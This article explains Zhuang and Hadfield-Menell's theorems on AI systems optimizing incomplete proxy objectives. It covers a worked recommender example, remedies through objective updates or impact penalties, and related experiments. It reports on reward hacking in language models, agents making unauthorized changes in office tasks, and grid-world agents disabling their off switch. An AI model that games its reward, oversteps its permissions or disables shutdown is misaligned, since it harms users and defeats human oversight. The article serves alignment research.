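# Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's remedies for incomplete AI objectives

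## What goes wrong when an AI pursues a fixed, incomplete objective?

Designers usually tell an AI system what to do by giving it an objective, a numerical score that the system tries to raise. The score rarely covers everything the designers care about. A video platform can easily count clicks, but it has no good way to measure whether watching leaves its users better off. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper for the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimizing a fixed and incomplete objective can leave the person it serves arbitrarily worse off. They offer two remedies: let the person update the objective as the world changes, or stop the system from changing whatever the objective omits.

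Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were both then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor at MIT, where he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, later co-chair of Hadfield-Menell's thesis committee, had described the problem informally some years before the paper. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The NeurIPS meta-review welcomed the paper for "formalizing accepted lore", which seems a fair description. The mathematics adds the conditions under which the lore is true.

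### The model

The *principal* is the person whose interests the AI is meant to serve, and the *agent* is the AI system that changes the world on the principal's behalf. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each measurable aspect of the world, called an *attribute*. The principal's *true utility*, U(s), is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so the principal always wants more of each.

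The model represents scarcity with a resource constraint. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is another continuous function that strictly increases in every attribute. Increasing any attribute therefore uses more of a shared resource, which the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, suggests thinking of as money. Each attribute also has a lower bound, bᵢ. Hadfield-Menell (2021) restates the model in his thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, and interprets these bounds as limits from outside the AI system. For example, users might change their behaviour or regulators might step in, which stops an attribute from degrading further.

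The principal can change the world only through the agent and cannot state U in full. The agent instead receives a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The rest are the *omitted attributes*. The agent moves continuously from its starting state through feasible states. In the long run, it brings the proxy to its highest attainable value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value. The basic model assumes nothing else about the path the agent takes.

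Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems are about proxies that omit attributes. A proxy can also include every attribute but weigh them badly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which bad weighting alone is enough for catastrophe.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

By Theorem 1, if the agent's path settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is a short swap argument.

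Suppose the agent has settled at a state where some omitted attribute, say community well-being, is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute very slightly frees a little of the resource, because C strictly increases in every attribute. The agent can use the freed resource to slightly increase an attribute that the proxy includes, say ad revenue. If the increase is small enough, the new state is still feasible. The proxy's value is higher in the new state because it depends on revenue but not on well-being. The original state therefore did not maximize the proxy, and the agent would not have settled there. The same swap is possible as long as any omitted attribute is above its floor.

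An AI pursuing a proxy objective can reduce well-being without being hostile to it, because an attribute the proxy omits counts only as a source of resources, worth using up for even a small gain.

Driving the omitted attributes to their minimum does not necessarily leave the principal worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may even be optimal. The principal might happily accept the trade if the minimum values are comfortable or the omitted attributes matter little.

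### When the losses outweigh the gains

Theorem 2 supplies the harm, and it needs two things.

The first is a compactness condition. For any level of utility u, consider all the states that satisfy the resource constraint and give the principal at least u, ignoring the floors. This set must be compact, which for sets of this kind means closed and bounded. So nobody can push the world indefinitely far in any direction without either running out of resources or dropping below u. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosopher's study of the model, gives a simple case where the condition fails. Let the constraint be x + y ≤ 5 and true utility be x + 2y. Removing a unit of x makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so an agent that maximizes y can keep reducing x forever, and the principal gains at every step.

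The other requirement is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If compactness holds, then for any utility level u, however low, any continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and any attribute the proxy omits, there is a threshold for that attribute. If the attribute's lowest possible value is below the threshold, maximizing the proxy brings true utility to u or lower in the limit. If the proxy keeps returning towards its maximum without converging to it, the guarantee is slightly weaker, and true utility keeps returning to such levels. The converse also holds, in that if compactness fails, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy and some path.

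The order of those choices matters because "arbitrarily worse off" means that, for any amount of loss, there are floors low enough that the agent will cause that much loss. It does not mean that the agent does unlimited damage in any one world.

Neth illustrates this with another example, which has two attributes, x and y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the agent starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6, and y cannot fall below 0, it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, so utility falls to about 4.25. With a floor of −10 under y, utility ends at about −5.7, and with a floor of −100, at about −95.7. However much the agent takes from y, it can never push x past 4.32, so almost everything it takes is wasted from the principal's point of view. But if the agent starts at (2, 2) with the floor at 0, the same proxy raises utility from 4 to about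 4.25. Neth writes, "The lower bound rescues us," and the objection is right on this point. The theorem shows that optimizing an incomplete proxy is harmful in worlds where an attribute missing from the proxy can get bad enough, but it does not show this for every world.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If utility never falls below some level m, then every state that satisfies the constraint gives the principal at least m. Without the floors, those states extend downwards without limit, so the set is not bounded. Yet a bad proxy can still harm a principal with such a utility function. Squashing x + y into the range from 0 to 1, for example, changes neither the agent's moves nor the principal's ranking of the states it passes through. This counts against compactness as a general account of when proxies do harm. It is less of a problem for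 the theorem, because a utility function with a lower bound could not fall below every level, as the theorem concludes.

### Sensitivity and diminishing returns

Checking compactness directly is awkward. Proposition 1 gives conditions that are easier to recognize, and it uses a quantity that the remedy of updating the objective also relies on. The *sensitivity* of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

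the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on that attribute in the current state. If a small increase in diversity adds utility at a rate of 2 and uses up the resource at a rate of 4, its sensitivity is 0.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gloss it as how much the principal cares about the attribute in the current state. The figure depends on where the world is now, and an attribute can go from trivial to urgent as it becomes scarce.

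Compactness holds if three things are true together:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero.
- U and C are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
- An extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount of resource.

The condition on sensitivity is the central economic assumption behind the result. As the agent puts more resources into the proxy's attributes, each additional unit adds less value, because returns diminish or costs rise. Meanwhile, the omitted attributes remain at least as valuable per unit of resource as they shrink, and often become more valuable. Eventually, shifting resources from the omitted attributes to the proxy's does more harm than good. The minimum cost ensures that the agent cannot keep making improvements indefinitely with almost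 no resources.

Separability is harder to accept. It means that the value of content diversity, for example, cannot depend on how healthy the community is. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* called it "an incredibly strong assumption" and complained that the paper also relied heavily, without making this clear, on the requirement for everything to increase in every attribute. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Neth's example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ violates the minimum-cost condition, since increasing x adds almost no cost when x is very low, yet compactness still holds.

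### A recommender system, worked through

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks content for users. Its designer cares about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and true utility is the sum of all four. Users have finite attention and the screen has finite space, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer settles on A + B as the proxy.

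The system begins with a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and well-being high. In this example, the starting state is (1, 1, 7, 7) and every attribute has a floor of 0. The squares sum to exactly 100, so one attribute can rise only if another falls, and true utility is 16. Suppose the agent raises A and B together by lowering C and D equally. Each attribute's sensitivity is 1 ÷ (2sᵢ).

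| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | True utility | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.07 | grows without limit as C and D near 0 |

At first, attention adds seven times as much true utility when the agent spends it on revenue and engagement as when it spends it on diversity and well-being, so shifting it there raises both the proxy and true utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and true utility reaches its maximum of 20. The agent continues because the proxy can still rise. This is *overoptimization*, the pursuit of a proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall. By (7, 7, 1, 1), true utility is back at its starting value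 of 16. The agent then makes its worst trade, giving up the last unit each of diversity and well-being for a total gain of 0.14 in revenue and engagement, which leaves true utility at 14.1.

A different pair of attributes would not have helped, because any proxy that adds up two of the four ends at 14.1 from this starting state.

Slowing the agent down would postpone the loss but not prevent it, because the principal chooses the proxy once and cannot act again. The agent in the basic model already moves gradually, along a continuous path that the table samples at five points. Early results offer little warning, since true utility stays above its starting level until the agent has made about 99% of its possible gain on the proxy. The loss comes from pursuing the fixed objective thoroughly. The later *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches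 the same conclusion with a quite different model, setting out conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe and the risk comes from extraordinary competence. Gradual movement helps only if somebody can change the proxy along the way or something keeps C and D out of the agent's reach.

Suppose the designers find a way to measure diversity as well and fix the proxy at A + B + C. Well-being still falls to 0, as Theorem 1 requires, but the other three attributes end at about 5.77 each, so true utility is 17.3. That is below the 20 available but above the 16 at the start, so the principal has gained from an incomplete proxy that nobody corrected. This happens because well-being cannot fall below 0, so the agent could take only 7 units of it, and the gains elsewhere exceeded that loss. If well-being could keep falling and still free some attention, however little, the loss would eventually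 exceed the gain under the theorem's conditions.

The loss in this example cannot grow without limit, even with lower floors. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it, and the agent would stop at zero. From this starting state, the loss from the two-attribute proxy is at most about 1.9 points. The unlimited losses of Theorem 2 require a constraint under which the agent keeps gaining by lowering an attribute further, as it does under Neth's constraint.

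## When does updating the objective prevent the harm?

In the recommender example, true utility peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5, but the agent keeps optimizing until utility falls below its starting level. A principal who could step in at the peak would keep the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as a protocol with regular check-ins.

### Check-ins and an off switch

The protocol divides time into intervals of fixed length δ. At the start of each interval, the principal sees the history of the world so far and either keeps the current proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. A replacement may include different attributes, but never more than J. Until the next check-in, the agent increases the latest proxy towards its highest feasible value, or does nothing if it is off. The protocol assumes that the agent obeys the principal's decisions.

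If the principal never changes the proxy, the model is the same as the fixed-objective model. The off switch alone means disaster is no longer guaranteed, because the principal can use it before anything happens. How much good the agent can do before the principal switches it off remains an open question.

Proposition 3 shows that, without further assumptions about the agent, the largest gain the principal can guarantee is zero, by switching the agent off at once. The proof uses a wasteful agent that raises one proxy attribute at a tiny rate ε while lowering an omitted attribute at the rate 1/ε. From (1, 1, 7, 7), such an agent could reach (1.01, 1, 0, 7) before the first check-in. The proxy A + B would rise by 0.01, while true utility would fall from 16 to about 9. More frequent check-ins do not help, because for any interval, however short, a small enough ε allows the same loss.

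Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and they respond by assuming an *efficient agent*, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as its gain on the proxy requires. Formally, it may move to a feasible state only if no other feasible state does at least as well on the proxy while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one closer. The state (1.01, 1, 0, 7) fails this test because (1.01, 1, 6.99, 7) scores the same on the proxy and leaves diversity almost unchanged. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an earlier supplement to the paper, assumes that the robot "will not purposelessly decrease the value of unmentioned attributes".

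An efficient agent can still cause harm. The agent in the worked example wasted nothing, but it still reduced true utility to 14.1. The efficiency assumption only ensures that whatever the agent takes from one attribute goes to another, so that a well-chosen proxy can make the exchange worthwhile.

### Why the right proxy helps, at least nearby

Under Theorem 3, the principal should name the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state, and the proxy should value them exactly as true utility does when the omitted attributes stay frozen at their current levels. Every efficient move that raises the proxy then also raises true utility within some neighbourhood of the current state. The theorem assumes that U is concave, C is convex, both are smooth, and every named attribute has a strictly higher sensitivity than every omitted one.

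The argument runs as follows.

1. Sensitivities change continuously, so the gap persists for some distance around the current state. Within that distance, every named attribute yields at least *a* units of true utility per unit of resource, and every omitted attribute yields at most *b*, with *a* greater than *b*.
2. An efficient agent never raises an omitted attribute, since that would use up resource without helping the proxy. It also never frees resource that it does not spend. Whatever it takes from the omitted attributes therefore goes into the named ones.
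3. If the agent moves an amount *r* of resource in this way, the principal gains at least *ar* and loses at most *br*.
4. These figures treat the slopes of U and C as constant, which they are not. The resulting error grows with the square of *r*, so for some constant M that depends on the curvature of U and C,

   change in true utility ≥ (*a* − *b*)*r* − M*r*².

For small enough *r*, the first term is larger and true utility rises. At (1, 1, 7, 7), for instance, moving one unit of attention from C and D to A and B adds 0.38 to true utility. It would add 0.43 if the slopes stayed constant, but curvature reduces the gain.

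The safe distance in the inequality is proportional to *a* − *b*, so it shrinks and the guarantee weakens as the sensitivities converge. The principal therefore has to be more careful as the remaining gains get smaller.

In a 2021 Imbue podcast, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell said that a proxy need not define what the principal wants in the long run. If the principal can update it fast enough, the proxy can "provide local directions of improvement for how your system should allocate its effort".

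### How often is often enough?

Proposition 4 combines these local improvements. If the agent's speed never exceeds ε, it travels at most εδ between check-ins. As long as every state within that distance lies inside the neighbourhood from Theorem 3, true utility rises throughout the interval. At each check-in, the principal names the attributes that are now the most sensitive and freezes the others at their new levels. (The paper's formula mistakenly uses the subscript for the named attributes instead of the one for the omitted attributes.) The principal can meet the condition by returning more often or by slowing the agent down. Slowing the agent would only postpone the loss if the proxy were fixed, but here it gives the principal time to update the proxy.

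To illustrate the limit, suppose the agent starts again from (1, 1, 7, 7) and raises each of the two named attributes by one unit a day, while the other two stay equal to each other as they fall. A principal who checks daily finds (5, 5, 5, 5) on day 4, sees that all four sensitivities are equal, and switches the agent off with true utility at its maximum of 20.

A principal who checks in every three days finds the attributes at (4, 4, 5.8, 5.8) on day 3. True utility is 19.7, and A and B are still the most sensitive attributes, so the principal keeps the proxy. By day 6 the agent has reached (7, 7, 1, 1) and lost the whole gain in true utility. C and D are now the most sensitive, so the principal names them instead, and the agent retraces its path, passing a true utility of 20 again without stopping. True utility is 19.7 on day 9 and 16 on day 12, when the world is back at (1, 1, 7, 7).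 The cycle repeats as long as the principal applies the rule on this schedule. A principal who first returned after A and B had passed 7 would find true utility below its starting value.

How often the objective is updated matters even though every change in this example is reversible. The slow principal picks the right attributes at every check-in but ends up with nothing, because the ranking goes out of date before the next check-in.

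### Where the guarantee lapses

Theorem 3 requires a strict gap in sensitivity between the attributes in the proxy and those left out, but the principal has some choice over where that gap falls. If J is 2 and the sensitivities are 5, 3, 3 and 1, the principal can include only the first attribute. The guarantee fails only when the top J + 1 attributes all tie, because any proxy with J or fewer attributes then leaves out at least one that ties for the highest sensitivity.

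In the recommender example, the state (2, 2, 2, 9.38) has a true utility of 15.38. A, B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.25, while D's is only 0.05, so moving attention away from D could raise true utility considerably. But if the principal names only A and B, an efficient agent may draw on either omitted attribute, C or D. If it raises A and B to 2.2 by drawing on D, true utility rises to 15.69. If it draws on C instead, true utility falls to 15.30, and it reaches 14.28 if the agent continues until C is gone. A principal who insists on a guarantee that true utility won't fall has to stop at 15.38, although 20 is feasible.

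The protocol tends to produce such ties. Each update raises the most sensitive attributes, which lowers their sensitivity until it equals that of others. For example, an agent that starts from (1, 1, 2, 9.70) and pursues A and B by drawing on D arrives at exactly this tied state. The earlier run reached 20 only because it started with two equal pairs, so the top three attributes did not tie until all four did. Holding C fixed would get the principal out of this state, but that also requires the other remedy.

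### What does the principal have to know?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing U and C, and that a principal who had U could simply give it to the agent. The reviewer added that people are often unaware of which attributes matter most to them, and asked how the principal might approximate the ranking. After reading the rebuttal, the reviewer wrote that it "did not really address my comments".

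Taken literally, the objection asks for more than the theorem needs. The proof uses slopes at the current state, not the whole of U or C. It would be enough for the principal to know three things:

- which few attributes would currently repay an extra unit of resource better than all the others;
- the rough exchange rates among those few, so that the agent does not sacrifice a valuable one for a lesser one;
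- how far the agent can move before the ranking changes.

A platform's designers may well be able to tell that the next slot on the screen should go to more varied content, even if they can't write down the value of every possible state. Judging how far the agent can safely move is harder because it depends on curvature.

Whatever one thinks of the demand for U, the rest of the objection seems logically right to me: the comparison has to cover the omitted attributes too, including any that nobody has thought of.

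The model limits how many attributes a proxy may contain, but not which ones. In the recommender example, once A and B have passed 5, the correct update puts C and D in the proxy. D is community well-being, which the designers left out because it is so hard to measure.

The remedy works for much the same reason as gradient descent, in which small enough steps along a slope always bring improvement, even if they follow only the steepest components. Another reviewer saw little more than this in the results. But they go further, because the principal chooses only which attributes to favour, while a programmer using gradient descent chooses the direction of each step. Theorem 3 holds for every efficient path nearby, whichever omitted attributes the agent draws on.

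The reviewer who asked about U also disputed a claim that the model shows that interaction is necessary, since the results show only that it is sufficient. The criticism is correct, as the paper's other remedy works without changing the proxy. In the published abstract, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call some degree of interactivity "desirable".

### Experiments with updated reward models

The closest practical counterpart to the protocol is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's judgments of a language model's answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model serves as the proxy. Developers can repeat the cycle with new judgments.

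*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the protocol. Ye and Benton trained a language model against a proxy grader, collected new expert feedback on its latest outputs, updated the grader and resumed training. In some versions they updated the grader when the expert's scores began to fall, and in others at fixed intervals. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models acted as the expert.

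Ye and Benton used training directly on the expert's scores as their benchmark. It raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each kind of grader recovered and how much less expert grading it needed than direct training.

| Proxy grader | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated, with training stopped once expert scores fell | 8% | 39% |
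| New written grading instructions each round | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrained on the expert's written feedback at fixed intervals | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Updating clearly helped, but the kind of update mattered. New instructions brought little further improvement after the first revision, and for research plans, graders with new instructions did no better than the original. When Ye and Benton retrained the story grader on the expert's numerical scores alone, overoptimization began within 200 training steps of every update.

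They also derived a local condition much like Theorem 3. To first order, training on the proxy raises the expert's score if the two graders' relative scores correlate positively on the model's current answers. In the experiments, this correlation weakened as training went on. In some later rounds, the expert's score fell even while the correlation was positive, so the local condition did not reliably predict the effect of many training steps.

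This experiment tests the protocol more than the theorem. It does not limit the grader to J attributes, and nobody checked whether the trained model was efficient in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. The expert was an AI system, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The results support the advice to keep updating the proxy, but they do not establish that naming the most sensitive attributes is the way to do it.

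Other experiments suggest that correcting a proxy helps only for a limited time. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), performance on a glucose-monitoring task deteriorated when training on a repaired proxy ran for much longer than the repair process had. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model once, using about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted the bad habits a counselling model had learned from it. Quality on an outside benchmark still rose and then fell, and the new bad habits were mostly different from the old ones.

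Repeated correction worked better. Every five training steps, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read a sample of outputs and propose a penalty for any habit that the reward model seemed to favour. The counselling score ended at 3.80 with these penalties, whereas without them it peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37. The final creative writing score was 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without, and by the end almost every story from the model without penalties contained the word "galactic".

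The evidence on how often to update is mixed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that periodic updates help more as they become more frequent, but also require more computation. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that longer intervals worked better. But they reweighted old judgments instead of collecting new ones, and they suspect that longer intervals helped because they reset part of the training algorithm at each update. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how often a principal should return with new information.

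Late corrections probably work less well in practice than in the model. In the recommender example, a principal who finds (7, 7, 1, 1) can have the agent undo its changes. Language models do not recover so easily. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of feedback and retraining, mostly with eight random seeds per method, and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after three rounds.

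The most robust method was to restart the language model from its original checkpoint in every round and train the reward model on all the judgments collected so far. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, as the protocol does, the model overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover in the remaining two. Restarting is easy with a language model in training, but a principal whose agent has already changed the world may be unable to undo those changes.

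## When does leaving everything else unchanged prevent the harm?

Updating the objective lets the agent reduce the omitted attributes and relies on the principal to step in before the losses grow large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy prevents those losses by requiring the agent to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. The agent may still change the attributes in its proxy in any way.

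### Every gain on the proxy is a true gain

Write s_J for the attributes in the proxy and s_K for the omitted ones. In Proposition 2, the proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes' starting values plugged in:

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾).

As long as the agent keeps the omitted attributes, s_K, at their starting values, the proxy and true utility are equal, so the agent cannot raise one without raising the other. This holds even if the agent is fast or wasteful, and the principal never has to check in. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper fairly called the proposition "more a definition than a theorem". All the difficulty is in getting an agent to keep the omitted attributes unchanged.

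Under the proposition, true utility cannot fall, but it may not rise either. In the recommender example, the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses all 100 units of attention. If the proxy is A + B, revenue plus engagement quality, then diversity and well-being each stay at 7 and together use 98 units. A² + B² can therefore be at most 2, so A + B is already at its maximum. If the proxy is A + C, revenue and diversity share 50 units, so the agent moves to (5, 1, 5, 7) and true utility rises from 16 to 18. Of the six possible pairs, four raise true utility by 2 and two leave it unchanged.

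A and B are the most sensitive attributes here, so they would be chosen under the updating remedy. They are useless when everything else is left unchanged, because the resources to increase one attribute in the proxy have to come from another attribute in it. The proxy therefore has to include an attribute worth reducing in order to increase another.

Freezing the omitted attributes also doesn't protect the principal if the objective gives the included attributes the wrong relative weights. If the designers overvalue revenue tenfold and use 10A + C, the agent ends at about (7.04, 1, 0.70, 7), where true utility is 15.74, slightly lower than at the start.

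### From constancy to a penalty on change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". If the designers could list everything that must stay constant, they would already have solved much of the problem. Practical methods therefore penalize change in general, an approach called *impact regularization*. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the common form:

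score = specified reward − λ × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state).

The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the weight λ. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed an early version with a large penalty. Their baseline was the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on.

A penalty on change is much weaker than the condition in Proposition 2. It only subtracts from the agent's reward, so the agent will still cause a side effect if the reward for doing so is high enough. This is partly deliberate, since some tasks can't be done without side effects.

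### The growing tree

The baseline closest to Proposition 2 is the starting state. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked how a principal could know U also objected to this part of the paper, using the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. An agent that must keep the height constant would have to keep cutting the tree. The reviewer concluded that the remedy applies only where the agent is the sole source of change, and after the rebuttal still thought that constancy is often undesirable, even if it were easy to achieve.

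The objection is correct. In the model, the principal always wants more of every attribute, so reducing any attribute destroys something of value.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) had already produced this behaviour in a small simulated world. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties they tried taught the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. Those agents scored 0, where 1 is ideal behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

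The natural fix is to compare the world with what would have happened without the agent. The tree grows and the customer eats whether or not the agent acts, so neither counts as the agent's doing. The guarantee is then that if the omitted attributes change only as they would have without the agent, a gain on the proxy leaves the principal better off than if the agent had done nothing, though not necessarily better off than at the start.

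This fix creates another problem, called *offsetting*. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a moving belt. If the agent had done nothing, the belt would have carried the vase to its destruction, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. Under several of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

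### Stepwise relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues avoid offsetting by resetting the baseline at every step. They compare the current state, s_t, with s′_t, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is therefore penalized only once for each change, at the step when it makes the change, and has no reason to undo a rescue later.

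Their measure of distance is the loss of access to other states:

1. The reachability of state y from state x is R(x; y) = max E[γ_r^N], where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. The discount γ_r is above 0 and at most 1. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there.
2. Some effects take time, as when an agent puts a vase on a moving belt. The measure therefore looks ahead. Let x_k be the state after k idle steps from x. Then V_y(x) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ R(x_k; y), summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with γ between 0 and 1.
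3. The distance is the average loss over all states, d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(V_y(s′_t) − V_y(s_t), 0), where |S| is the number of states.
4. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β is the weight.

Averaging over states penalizes large losses more than small ones. In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, pushing it into a corner ruled out more future states than pushing it aside, so the agent took the longer route and kept the box out of the corner.

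*Attainable utility preservation*, which Hadfield-Menell developed with Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, generalizes this idea. It replaces reachability with the agent's ability to score well on a set of other reward functions, and it penalizes both gains and losses in that ability. In a further test by Krakovna and colleagues, with a baseline in which the agent never acts, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for any change did not.

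With the stepwise baseline, an agent using either measure avoided interference and offsetting and kept the box out of the corner. But these are proofs of concept in tiny grid worlds, and the researchers could perfectly simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing. They also chose β separately for each world, keeping the value that scored best on the designer's true preferences. The agent never saw those preferences, but the tuning relied on them, and an impact penalty is supposed to work without that knowledge.

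### What a better baseline leaves unsolved

Doing nothing is not always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, when the alternative is a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for useful repairs. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward does not reduce the penalty.

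In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes a great deal. A high weight on the penalty for change then makes the agent do nothing, while a low weight fails to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues warn that tuning the weight can switch the agent directly from one outcome to the other.

The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is bad. An agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste may prefer releasing a little poison to releasing a lot of oxygen. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri use such cases, without experiments, to argue that none of three leading methods for limiting side effects is ready for real-world use.

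Relative reachability can also fail to penalize reversible harm. In the recommender example, the system can reverse every change it makes, so with γ_r = 1 it incurs no penalty anywhere on its path, even as true utility falls from 20 to 14.1. A lower γ_r penalizes the harmful moves, but it also penalizes the helpful ones, since any move puts some states further away. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes attainable utility preservation because the futures it protects are the agent's own options, and the same criticism explains this gap. A platform that can still restore diversity has lost no options, even though its users are already worse off.

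### Side effects in language-model agents

Current AI agents cause side effects while doing what people ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of eleven models from early 2026 on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the models guessed instead of asking. Without those tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

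The researchers counted these changes by listing the ones each task permitted and treating nearly everything else as off limits. This is close to Proposition 2, and much easier than listing everything that matters. But it works because software logs every change in a simulated office, and there is no comparable record of what a recommender system does to community well-being.

Penalties reduce side effects in such agents, but sometimes make the agents less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for other teams that risked damaging the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to a language-model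 agent in a text game and cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% at about the same reward. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained on a penalty without any task reward never succeeded at the task.

These results are encouraging for penalties, but in both successful cases somebody had already specified what counted as harm. They therefore provide little evidence about penalizing change without such a list.

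Researchers also disagree about whether the task or the penalty should take priority when they conflict. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks a form of attainable utility preservation above the task. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, put the task first and let the agent sacrifice only a set amount of performance to avoid side effects. Their order makes sense for the harms they consider, which are undesirable but not catastrophic, but it would be a poor choice for the losses in Theorem 2.

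### Combining the two remedies

Neither remedy alone guarantees the best feasible state, so Proposition 5 combines them. In each round, the principal names the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest at their current values. The proxy is again true utility with the unnamed attributes fixed at those values. Under the model's assumptions, repeating this converges to the principal's optimum.

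At the state (2, 2, 2, 9.38), a principal who only updates the proxy may have to stop, because the agent might draw on C when it should draw on D. The combination lets the principal forbid that. A, B and C tie for most sensitive, and *Avoiding the Midas Touch* allows the principal to break ties arbitrarily, so suppose the principal picks A.

| Round | Proxy covers | Held fixed | State afterwards | True utility |
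|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (2, 2, 2, 9.38) | 15.38 |
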